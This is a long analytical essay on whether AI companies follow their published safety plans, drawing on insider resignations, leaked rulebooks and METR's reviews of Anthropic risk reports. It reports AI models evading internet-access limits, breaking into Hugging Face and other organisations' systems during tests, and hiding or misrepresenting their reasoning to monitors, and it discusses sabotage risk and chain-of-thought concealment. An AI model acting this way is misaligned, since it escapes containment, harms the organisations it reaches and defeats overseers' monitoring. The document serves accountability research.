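Karnofsky and Hubinger described Anthropic's policy while working for the company. Most other insiders who have spoken about safety had already left their jobs or asked reporters to withhold their names, and most of them worked at OpenAI. They know things outsiders can't see, such as how much computing power a team received or what the company let its researchers publish. Nearly all of them criticise their employers, but very few say a company published one plan and followed another.

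### David Robinson and the culture behind the reports

David Robinson was better placed than most to compare OpenAI's public statements with its conduct. In three and a half years there, he led transparency work on the safety team and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of the company's most advanced models. He also led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese account of his resignation. On 3 October 2026, The Atlantic published his reasons for leaving under the title "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

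Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). OpenAI releases a model, sees what goes wrong and strengthens its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that a company working this way is bound to fail sometimes, and that the failures get bigger as the models become more capable. He mentioned the break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI noticed while it was happening. Even after OpenAI tightened its security, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model down, which OpenAI had designed it to do.

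Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. In September, OpenAI compared its safety cases to those in aviation and nuclear power, but Robinson never met a colleague there with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. People with that experience may have worked in parts of the company he didn't know, but he would probably have met them if they had much influence on the safety reports.

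In the press accounts of the essay, Robinson blames OpenAI's culture and does not say that the reports were false or that the company hid the grounds for its decisions from the public. The problem, as The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) put it, "isn't a missing rule". OpenAI had also been open about much of what he criticises. It had promoted iterative deployment in a public post in 2025, and it disclosed the failed shutdown itself. Robinson's view is therefore close to one that Collman and colleagues leaned towards, that a company does roughly what it says it does but this is not safe enough.

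His apparent silence about the accuracy of the reports is only weak evidence that they were accurate. He oversaw them, so criticising them would have meant criticising his own work, and he may still have a duty of confidentiality. But if he had known that a dozen reports had misled the public, he could have told a much more damaging story than one about culture.

OpenAI told Reuters that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that the company was also tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. OpenAI had paused training in September and had just cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is some evidence for its account.

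The two sides largely agreed about the danger. Robinson quoted Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier, as writing that there was a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Robinson concluded that a company in this position can no longer rely on learning from its mistakes. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes a passage in which he still described his former colleagues as people who "try to make good choices".

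### The Superalignment team's computing power

Two years earlier, Jan Leike had made a similar complaint about OpenAI's priorities. Leike, the company's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people. Both left in May 2024. As Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, Leike thought the company had come to put products ahead of safety. In a thread quoted by Lawfare, he also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling to get enough computing power for its research.

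William Saunders, who worked on the same team, gave much the same reason for leaving. He said he hadn't wanted to end up working for "the Titanic of AI", according to Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*.

In mid-2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment safety team. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that the company never kept this promise, as Nolan (2025) recalled in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. In 2026 the New Yorker reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, according to a summary by Tech Brew.

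OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after making the pledge, so it could argue that it had meant to provide more chips later. According to Lawfare, the best explanation for the team's end was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. But the company's teams together may have wanted more chips than it had, and managers may have given them to the teams whose products would bring in money.

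Whichever explanation is correct, this case counts against the idea that publishing a goal makes a company work towards it. OpenAI had named a figure in public, but its managers apparently still did not provide the computing power. At Anthropic, late work on the classifiers could have delayed a model. OpenAI could miss its target without delaying a product, and outsiders could not measure how much computing power the team was getting.

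OpenAI announced a new Safety and Security Committee the month Leike left. Goldman (2024) reports in *Exodus at OpenAI* that some of the remaining staff moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record. In 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the New Yorker that his outlook did not match much traditional thinking on AI safety. According to Tech Brew, he said the company would keep running "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

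In another complaint from 2024, this one about testing, an anonymous employee told The Washington Post that OpenAI had planned a launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe. "We basically failed at the process," the employee said, as quoted in techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi*. The word "failed" suggests that staff accepted the testing process as a rule and fell short of it, rather than seeing it as a formality that would never affect the launch date.

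### What staff may publish

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six of the thirteen stayed anonymous, according to TIME. They argued that AI companies hold important unpublished information about their systems, and that the public cannot rely on all of the companies to share it voluntarily. Employees could inform the public instead, but the signatories wrote, in a passage quoted by Quartz, that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns" except to the companies that might be failing to deal with those concerns.

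The signatories objected to what companies leave out of their public documents, but did not accuse any company of publishing a false one. Someone who reads only the published plan does not know what is missing, and the people who do know may not be free to talk about it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee. A hotline may help an employee whose managers haven't heard about a problem, but it does little if they already know and have decided to do nothing. Altman sat on the committee at first but had left it by September.

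Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories who gave their names, worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. He told Goldman that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. If he is right, some of the company's published research on risk had gone through people whose job was to protect its reputation, as critics of safety documents suspect. However, he was speaking about research papers and did not say that the same people edited system cards.

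Kokotajlo also thought OpenAI had abandoned a plan that he and his colleagues had in 2022. They had hoped to persuade AI companies to commit voluntarily to what they would do if a model became dangerous, and then to use those commitments as a template for law. When OpenAI opposed a Californian safety bill, SB 1047, Kokotajlo called its position "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". He and Saunders wrote to the bill's sponsor that the company's objections "do not seem in good faith". They were accusing OpenAI of giving the public reasons it did not believe. This was a judgement about motives, and Kokotajlo had left the company before it stated those objections.

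Miles Brundage knew OpenAI's leaders better than Kokotajlo did. In more than six years at the company, he advised its executives and board on preparing for AI that rivals human intelligence, and set up its programme for outside experts to look for flaws in its products. When he resigned in October 2024, he said he had disagreed with OpenAI over which research he could publish and that "the constraints have become too much", according to Business Insider. He also thought that working there had biased his research. Fortune (2024) likewise reported that he wanted fewer constraints on his work.

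The limits on Brundage's work may have been proper. Most companies control what their employees publish under the company's name, and policy research can reveal commercial plans even if it contains no technical secrets. Brundage also did not leave on bad terms. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reported that OpenAI offered to support his future work. His account is therefore less dramatic than Kokotajlo's, and perhaps more persuasive, because he was a senior adviser with little apparent grievance who still thought he could speak more freely about AI policy from outside the company.

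### A disputed account of GPT-2

In March 2025, Brundage accused OpenAI of misrepresenting its history. The company had published a post, "How we think about safety and alignment", explaining why it had been slow to release its GPT-2 language model in 2019. In 2019, it had said that people might misuse the model, and some outside researchers had dismissed this as exaggeration or a publicity stunt. In the new post, OpenAI attributed its caution to a belief that highly capable AI would arrive in one sudden leap, and that companies needed to practise for it by treating weak models as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expected progress to be gradual and considered so much caution unnecessary.

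Brundage was closely involved in the GPT-2 release and denied that it was based on the idea of a sudden leap. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which he considered entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He feared that the new history would make people who raised concerns look like alarmists and require them to produce overwhelming evidence of immediate danger before anyone acted. Without that evidence, he wrote, the attitude would be "just keep shipping". He praised most of the post. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

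This is one of the few cases in which a former insider has disputed a specific statement OpenAI published about safety. Brundage knew how the company had released GPT-2. Outsiders can check part of his account because the staged release was public, but not what every decision-maker was thinking. Some of the company's leaders may have worried about a sudden leap without telling him, or reinterpreted their own motives six years later.

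His concern also complicates the argument that publishing improves decisions. An official history that employees take seriously can make their decisions better or worse. If a post presents past caution as a mistake, the next person who asks for a delay may be less likely to get one, even if the company's written rules stay the same.

When OpenAI published a new Preparedness Framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was "overall happy" to see it updated but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI had abandoned a promise, made in the earlier framework, to test versions of a model that it had trained further to make them better at risky subjects, such as bioengineering. Testing these versions gives a better idea of what a determined attacker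 might achieve than testing the ordinary model does.

Anyone could have found this change by comparing the two frameworks, though Zhu's research suggests readers often miss such changes. Adler's experience helped him recognise which deleted sentence mattered. His complaint does not show whether OpenAI had been doing the tests. If it hadn't, the revision weakened the promise but brought the published plan closer to what the company was doing.

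### Uncertainty about the rules inside OpenAI

The same article quotes an anonymous former OpenAI employee who said that information about safety procedures was "very siloed" even internally. The person "could never really tell what we had promised", whether the company had kept its promises or who was responsible for them. This is the opposite of the common knowledge that Karnofsky described at Anthropic, and it means employees can't quote the company's promises in meetings if they don't know what they are.

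Obsolete did not say what job this person had done. It would be alarming if a tester didn't know which tests the company had promised, but unremarkable if a designer had never read the safety framework. OpenAI told Obsolete that it had recently put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group. Shortly after the reporter asked for comment, it published the new framework, which had more detail about who decides what. When asked about a Financial Times report that it had cut testing from months to days, OpenAI referred to the new framework and said that its safety practices were still "really rigorous".

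A dispute in October 2026 exposed more confusion about the rules. OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety and alignment, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and said they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. They replied with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to the letter, the company was still writing its policies during the investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had discussed limits on AI development with people at other companies, and believed that senior OpenAI staff supported this. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access she had asked the company to remove.

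OpenAI relied on its written policies, while the three dismissed employees relied on what they called "the working norms of the time". Both accounts could be accurate. Staff may have become used to sharing information with outside safety organisations more freely than the policies allowed, and managers may have tolerated or even encouraged this until October. If so, the dismissals changed the company's practice but not its written policies. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to judge. Joshua Achiam, who had left his job as the company's chief futurist in July, complained that it had not explained what kind of information the three had mishandled.

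The letter also contains one of the warmest descriptions of OpenAI by former staff. They wrote that they could raise concerns and disagree openly, and that the company encouraged them to consult independent experts. This praise deserves some weight because people usually have little reason to praise an employer that has just dismissed them. However, these former employees did have a reason, since their defence depended on showing that openness had been normal.

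They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to abandon its promise to give outside assessors ongoing access similar to that of employees. OpenAI began hosting outside assessors in November, so it did not abandon the promise altogether. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether those assessors get as much access as OpenAI promised.

### Fears about unreleased models

The largest group of insiders spoke to Axios for *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, November 2026), which cited more than two dozen sources on debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models had hidden their reasoning or given human monitors a misleading version of it. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these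 models safely, and some thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. Researchers and employees also feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

The public learns little about unreleased models from system cards. Outsiders have to wait for Anthropic's risk reports and may see only a redacted version. The sources told the public about some of these dangers sooner than the companies' regular documents might have.

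But the companies' leaders had not been reassuring the public. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment had written that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new requirements that could slow its releases. Six days after the article appeared, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The anonymous sources and the official spokespeople held similar views on the size of the danger but differed more on whether executives would act on it.

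The report is hard to assess because its sources are anonymous. Mills described them as familiar with the internal debates, so some may not have been employees, and the article does not include a count for each company. Still, more than two dozen people is a large group for one article, which makes them harder to dismiss as a single disgruntled team.

### How the claims fit the four kinds of gap

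Most of the testimony concerns three of the gaps that Larkfield illustrated: omission, wrong emphasis and broken promises. The table also includes Tech Brew's report that some insiders told the New Yorker that OpenAI's charter, its founding statement of purpose, no longer guided the company's behaviour.

| Witness | What they were in a position to see | What they allege |
|---|---|---|
| David Robinson (2026) | Safety reports for 12 launches | Wrong emphasis |
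| Jan Leike (2024) | The Superalignment team | Wrong emphasis |
| William Saunders | The same team | Wrong emphasis |
| Sources on the team's computing power (2024, 2026) | The team's resources | Broken promise |
| The Washington Post's source (2024) | A launch, in an unknown role | A failure to follow the process |
| "Right to Warn" signatories (2024) | Various jobs at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Omission |
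| Daniel Kokotajlo (2024) | Governance research | Omission and wrong emphasis |
| Miles Brundage (2024, 2025) | Policy advice and the GPT-2 release | Limits on publishing and a misleading history |
| Anonymous former employee (2025) | Unknown | Promises that staff could not follow |
| Steven Adler (2025) | Safety research, then published documents | A promise dropped quietly |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni (2026) | Alignment research and work with outside assessors | Unclear internal rules |
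| Axios's sources (2026) | Debates about unreleased models | Wrong emphasis |
| The New Yorker's insiders (2026) | Unknown | A charter that no longer guides the company |

None of the thirteen alleges that a company had a second written plan that contradicted its published safety framework, as Larkfield's launch manual did. Only the New Yorker's insiders come close to alleging this, because if the published charter doesn't guide OpenAI, something else must. But the charter is a broad statement of purpose, and OpenAI could neglect it while running every test in its Preparedness Framework.

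The count would be higher if it included unwritten plans. Staff at OpenAI may have learned to expect the company to keep its launch date whenever that conflicted with safety work. Leike's account and the story about the party could both be read this way. A critic could therefore count several complaints about emphasis as evidence of a separate plan. But to show that there was one, witnesses would have to describe what happened at each launch where the date and safety work conflicted, and most of them spoke more generally.

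An employee can distrust a company's leaders without objecting to its safety policies. In one online discussion, a former OpenAI employee said that untrustworthy leadership had been a significant reason for leaving and that bad safety policies had not. Such a person might find nothing wrong with a safety framework but doubt that the leaders would follow it when doing so became expensive.

### How much weight the testimony can bear

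Unhappy employees are more likely than contented ones to resign and speak to reporters, so the number of critics is a poor measure of how common their view is. Suppose Larkfield has 3,000 employees. If 2% of them think it neglects safety and one in five of those speaks out, the public hears from 12 critics. It would also hear from 12 if half the staff thought so and only one in 125 of them dared to speak.

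The great majority of OpenAI employees threatened to quit in November 2023 unless Altman returned as chief executive, and most seemed satisfied by the following summer, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Their loyalty is evidence that they liked working for Altman, but it doesn't tell us much about safety reports that many of them had no reason to read. Employees still at the company have also expressed concern. In 2026, 394 of them signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, according to Korbak and colleagues.

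Kokotajlo's estimate of departures is a better measure than the number of public critics. He estimated that of about 30 people at OpenAI who had worked on the safety of highly capable AI, only about 16 remained in August 2024. Any team can lose a few unhappy employees, but losing nearly half of a group within months is less common. Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone's reasons, though, and some may have left for better jobs.

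When Robinson's essay appeared, one reader suggested that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and have sold. 爱范儿 reported that others suspected the warnings were marketing for a share offering. But an employee who still holds shares normally loses money if a warning damages the company, so owning them can make criticism more credible. A person who has already sold enough to retire can afford to speak. This explains the timing of the criticism but doesn't make it false. Current staff who defend the company usually have a financial interest too.

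Legal terms probably distort the evidence more than money does. In 2024, OpenAI employees who refused to sign its confidentiality agreements lost their equity, according to Quartz. A former employee with such an agreement can say fairly safely that the culture is broken or that products come first. It would be much riskier to describe how an internal launch manual contradicts the public framework. So even if separate internal plans were common, we would expect to hear many complaints about priorities and few about those plans. The October 2026 dismissals may have made staff even more cautious.

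Few employees could see enough to compare the public and internal accounts of safety. They would have needed to know what the company had published, what its internal rules were and what happened at a launch. Leike knew how much computing power his own team had but not necessarily why other teams got more. Kokotajlo said that he had no access to what happened behind the scenes after the board crisis of 2023. The anonymous employee who couldn't tell what OpenAI had promised had no way to judge whether it had kept those promises. Robinson is the main exception, so it matters that his reported complaint was about culture.

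The evidence also covers companies very unevenly. None of these accounts concerns Meta or xAI, and Google DeepMind appears only through two signatures on a letter that made general claims about the industry. A reader commenting on Obsolete's article wondered whether the trouble was particular to OpenAI or whether other companies were "just better at hiding it". The testimony cannot settle that question, because OpenAI has attracted more press attention than most of its rivals, and reporters who already know several of its former employees can more easily find another.

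The claim about the Superalignment team's computing power is the most useful one here. OpenAI publicly promised the team a specific amount, and several people with knowledge of the team said the company broke that promise. Fortune and the New Yorker reported this two years apart, but they may have shared some sources, so the second report may not be fully independent of the first. OpenAI's records of how it divided its chips between teams would show whether it kept the promise.

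## Cases where internal records can be compared with published ones

Most of the documents that could show whether an AI company follows its published plan are still private, including OpenAI's records of how it divided its chips. Outsiders have seen such records in only a few cases, when a reporter obtained them, the company disclosed them after an accident, or the company let a reviewer read them under agreed conditions.

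### Meta's rulebook for chatbots

The nearest real equivalent to Larkfield's launch manual is an internal Meta rulebook called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) made parts of it public on 14 August 2025. Staff and contractors used the rulebook, which ran to more than 200 pages, to decide which behaviour to accept when they built and trained the company's chatbots. One passage allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though another prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document stated that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

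Meta confirmed that the rulebook was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the company had clear policies for its AI characters that "prohibit content that sexualizes children". He called the passages erroneous and said Meta had removed them, which it did only after Reuters asked about them. He also admitted that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta left other passages Reuters had questioned unchanged and declined to release the revised rulebook. The next day Senator Josh Hawley told Meta to preserve its records for Congress. *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025) complained that Meta had retracted the rules only once they came to light. Meta later changed its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers (The Decoder, 2025).

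In Meta's case, unlike the former employees' complaints, a written internal rule contradicted the policy the company described in public. A contractor who followed the rulebook correctly could have trained a chatbot to do what the policy prohibited. Another senator, Markey, noticed a second contradiction in that Meta's staff had written rules for how chatbots should talk to children, with an eight-year-old in one example, even though the company supposedly bars children from its platforms.

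It is less clear whether anyone intended the contradiction. The people who approved the 200 pages may not have read every example, much as QinetiQ approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports. Meta's staff had also written that the standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" behaviour, so they may have seen the standards as outer limits, though someone still had to write the passage about children. The rulebook covered everyday content, not catastrophic risk, so it is weak evidence of whether Meta follows its framework for dangerous capabilities.

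### OpenAI's pledge and the New Yorker memos

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. Outsiders still know the team's actual share only from press reports, and the New Yorker put it at 1% to 2%. Tech Brew, summarising the New Yorker, also reported that the team got the company's oldest hardware.

The two percentages may be shares of different totals. OpenAI had pledged 20% of the computing power it owned or had ordered by mid-2023, and it went on buying chips. If its total had doubled by the time somebody measured the team's share, 2% of the new total would equal 4% of the old one, still only a fifth of what OpenAI had promised. An OpenAI representative seemed confused and answered, "That's not, like, a thing," when the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety.

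The New Yorker's investigation, published in April 2026, drew on memos by Ilya Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he ran Anthropic. The most useful part for this comparison concerns OpenAI's charter, which committed OpenAI to stop competing with another developer, and help it, if that developer came close to safely building highly capable AI first. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, Amodei's main safety demand was that OpenAI keep this promise. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had received the right to veto any merger between OpenAI and such a developer.

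If Amodei's notes are right, OpenAI could no longer keep the promise in its charter without another company's consent, and people who read only the charter would not have known. The contract is part of the operative plan because the company has to obey it. Amodei now runs a competitor, but he wrote the notes before Anthropic existed, and anyone with access to the contract could check them.

Most of the other documents that Tech Brew describes are about Altman's character. Sutskever's memos accused him of lying, and Amodei blamed him for the company's problems. These are senior colleagues' opinions, not records of a safety decision. The directors who removed Altman in 2023 alleged more specifically that he had deceived them about safety protocols. OpenAI announced in 2024 that an outside investigation had found no conduct requiring his removal, but the investigators produced no written report,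 so there is nothing to compare with the announcement.

### The version of o1 that OpenAI tested

OpenAI itself disclosed in the system card for o1, a model it released in December 2024, that its own tests for catastrophic risk and the attacks by outside testers had used a "near-final" version. It ran some other safety tests on the released version. OpenAI argued that the earlier results still applied because the last round of training had mainly improved how the model followed instructions and formatted its answers.

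Larkfield would have broken its promise to test the final model if it had tested a different version instead, as OpenAI did. OpenAI told readers which version it had tested, so the card can be faulted at most for its emphasis. A person who read only the scores would assume they came from the released model. OpenAI may well have been right that the difference was small, but somebody would have to repeat the same tests on the released version to find out.

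### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the company disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but they describe nearly the same arrangement. The newspaper reported that responsibility for biological and cyber risks had passed to senior staff in existing teams, which OpenAI doesn't dispute. OpenAI told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that it had "not disbanded" the team, and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

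Whether this counts as disbanding a team depends partly on what "disbanding" means. It matters more who can now tell the leadership that a model has become too dangerous. When The Next Web published its article, OpenAI had not said whom the work reported to, so outsiders lacked a fact they needed to judge the published framework. The new arrangement could work better than the old one. The Next Web noted that specialists who sit with the engineers may spot a problem sooner than a central team, although no single team then sees every risk. Organisation charts from June and August would settle most of the factual dispute.

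### What METR saw in 2025

Reviewers invited by a company can read whole documents, which reporters can seldom do. In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR two drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, one complete and one with the planned redactions. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developers' wishes, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. Little depended on the result, because Anthropic (2025) had already determined that the model was below the relevant threshold and was testing a process it might use later.

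METR also read an internal critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its argument seemed to need. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may keep the intentions but learn not to write them down.

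Anthropic first answered that its training had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details about how it knew this, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer who had only compared the published text with what Anthropic's staff believed would have found no difference, because the staff were mistaken too.

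The redactions were fairly small and covered Anthropic's data filtering, its training methods, the differences between model generations and the progress of its internal research. METR agreed that publishing these passages would help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models, and thought the public lost little without them. But it recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted evidence on how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and Anthropic added some information about it. METR's list of objections fell from 23 in an earlier draft of its review to 12 in the final one, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them.

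METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, in case those answers were misleading, but it could interview only one. That person's account broadly matched the company's. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication and made no changes.

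### A survey of 16 employees

When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. In its sabotage report on the model, it wrote that "0 of 16 participants" thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

The survey first produced a different result, with three people answering that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Staff running the survey then contacted these five people, and Anthropic concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic published the initial answers in the model's system card, but not in the document that made the argument. METR judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026)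 that the wording "somewhat overstates the results".

Anthropic's first full risk report said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. When METR reviewed the report, it learned that one participant had never directly answered the question, even after a follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an accurate summary would have been that one person didn't answer and fifteen put the chance below 50%. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text.

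The survey questions were also weak. "Unlikely", meaning anything under 50%, was the lowest answer available, so an estimate of 45% would have counted as evidence that the model was safe. The most important question came under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think anyone had pressed these people hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

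Karnofsky had described pressure to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities, but gave no example of a changed result. Five people at Anthropic gave an inconvenient answer that February, and after colleagues contacted them, the published total included none of those answers. They may have changed their minds for good reasons. But the risk report's summary did not show that anyone had disagreed, so its readers could not have known to ask about those reasons.

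METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based this view on its own tests and on months of customer use that had not automated any important field of science. If it had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

At least one private correction, by contrast, made a model look less dangerous than the published result had. Anthropic had published a test result suggesting that Opus 4.6 was good at carrying out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, but it told METR that the experiments had faults and that the model probably performed worse than reported. A company that wrote only to reassure would be unlikely to overstate its model's danger by mistake.

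The sabotage report had five redactions. METR thought none of the missing passages would have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review. It asked for one redaction to the review, and METR reworded a minor point to reveal less about how the company had changed its training.

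### More access and more redactions

Outside reviewers saw much more of Anthropic later in 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), all of METR, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), working only from the company's internal version. Anthropic could again have blocked publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. By then METR had begun a second project with far more access. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from 12 August, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In October, Anthropic described the arrangement as "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

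The second project allowed the closest comparison yet between a public statement and a private one. In the public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the measures Anthropic watches for early signs of acceleration. METR thought that describing the result as about two would have informed readers better than describing it as below two.

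Anthropic's public sentence fairly reported its best guess but left out a doubt. Because the company's threshold for automated research, as redefined in July, also depends on progress at double the normal rate, that doubt was about whether the company had crossed the threshold. Readers of the public version learned that it had not, but only the private version showed how close it was. Larkfield made a similar omission when it did not mention that its tests lasted two days.

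In November, METR published its own estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The public can check little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

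In the 2025 pilot, METR saw a limited set of papers and Anthropic redacted little that mattered. METR later had much better access and saw evidence that Anthropic was far less willing to publish. Outsiders now have better reason to trust METR's conclusion but fewer ways to test it. The redactions may be justified, since a rival could use a detailed account of what makes AI research faster. The number of redactions is also a poor measure of secrecy, because a company doesn't need to redact material it never shows to a reviewer.

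Anthropic also withheld details of a safety incident from the public. Its own model, Claude, reviewed the full report and assessed the incident as important and publishable in some form, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review of the report but had not done so by the time the article appeared.

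### Employees who can read the full text

Anthropic's own staff can make some of the same comparisons. In the 2025 pilot, the company let its Stress-Testing Team, and technical employees more broadly, see the redacted passages. For a later report on the model Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked the internal and external reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. Williams and Freund note that the February 2026 policy lets staff report possible violations through an anonymous channel.

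Because at least 200 employees read the complete text, Anthropic would find it hard to contradict that text in public. Somebody would probably object, and might resign or talk to a reporter. Wide access is less useful against mistakes in the full text. Technical employees could read the pilot report, but a question from METR led Anthropic to look again at its training. Employees who know about a misleading omission may also be unable to explain it to the public without revealing what the company left out.

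### Safeguards that were switched off

The safeguards that companies describe in system cards for their released models may be missing when staff use the same models. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI told reporters in September 2026 that companies often had not deployed their safeguards internally. He added that the tests companies publish may not represent how they actually use the models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents but did not say which.

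The companies have confirmed two examples. OpenAI said that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face. After OpenAI disclosed that incident, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. These models ran without the monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic uses on its public versions.

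A company can have a good reason to turn safeguards off. For example, testers measuring how well a model can hack have to remove the filter that would make it refuse. In these cases the companies relied on the test environment to contain the model, but the environment failed to do so. A reader of a system card would have learned about the filter and might have assumed it was always on.

Anthropic disclosed another lapse, which is harder to explain as a testing decision. Its classifiers against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web. These classifiers were Karnofsky's best example of a published goal that made the whole company cooperate. They may well have worked on the public service while nobody noticed that contractors were using the model by another route. Anthropic said it published such failures partly so that other developers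 would check for them.

### Scores for public evidence

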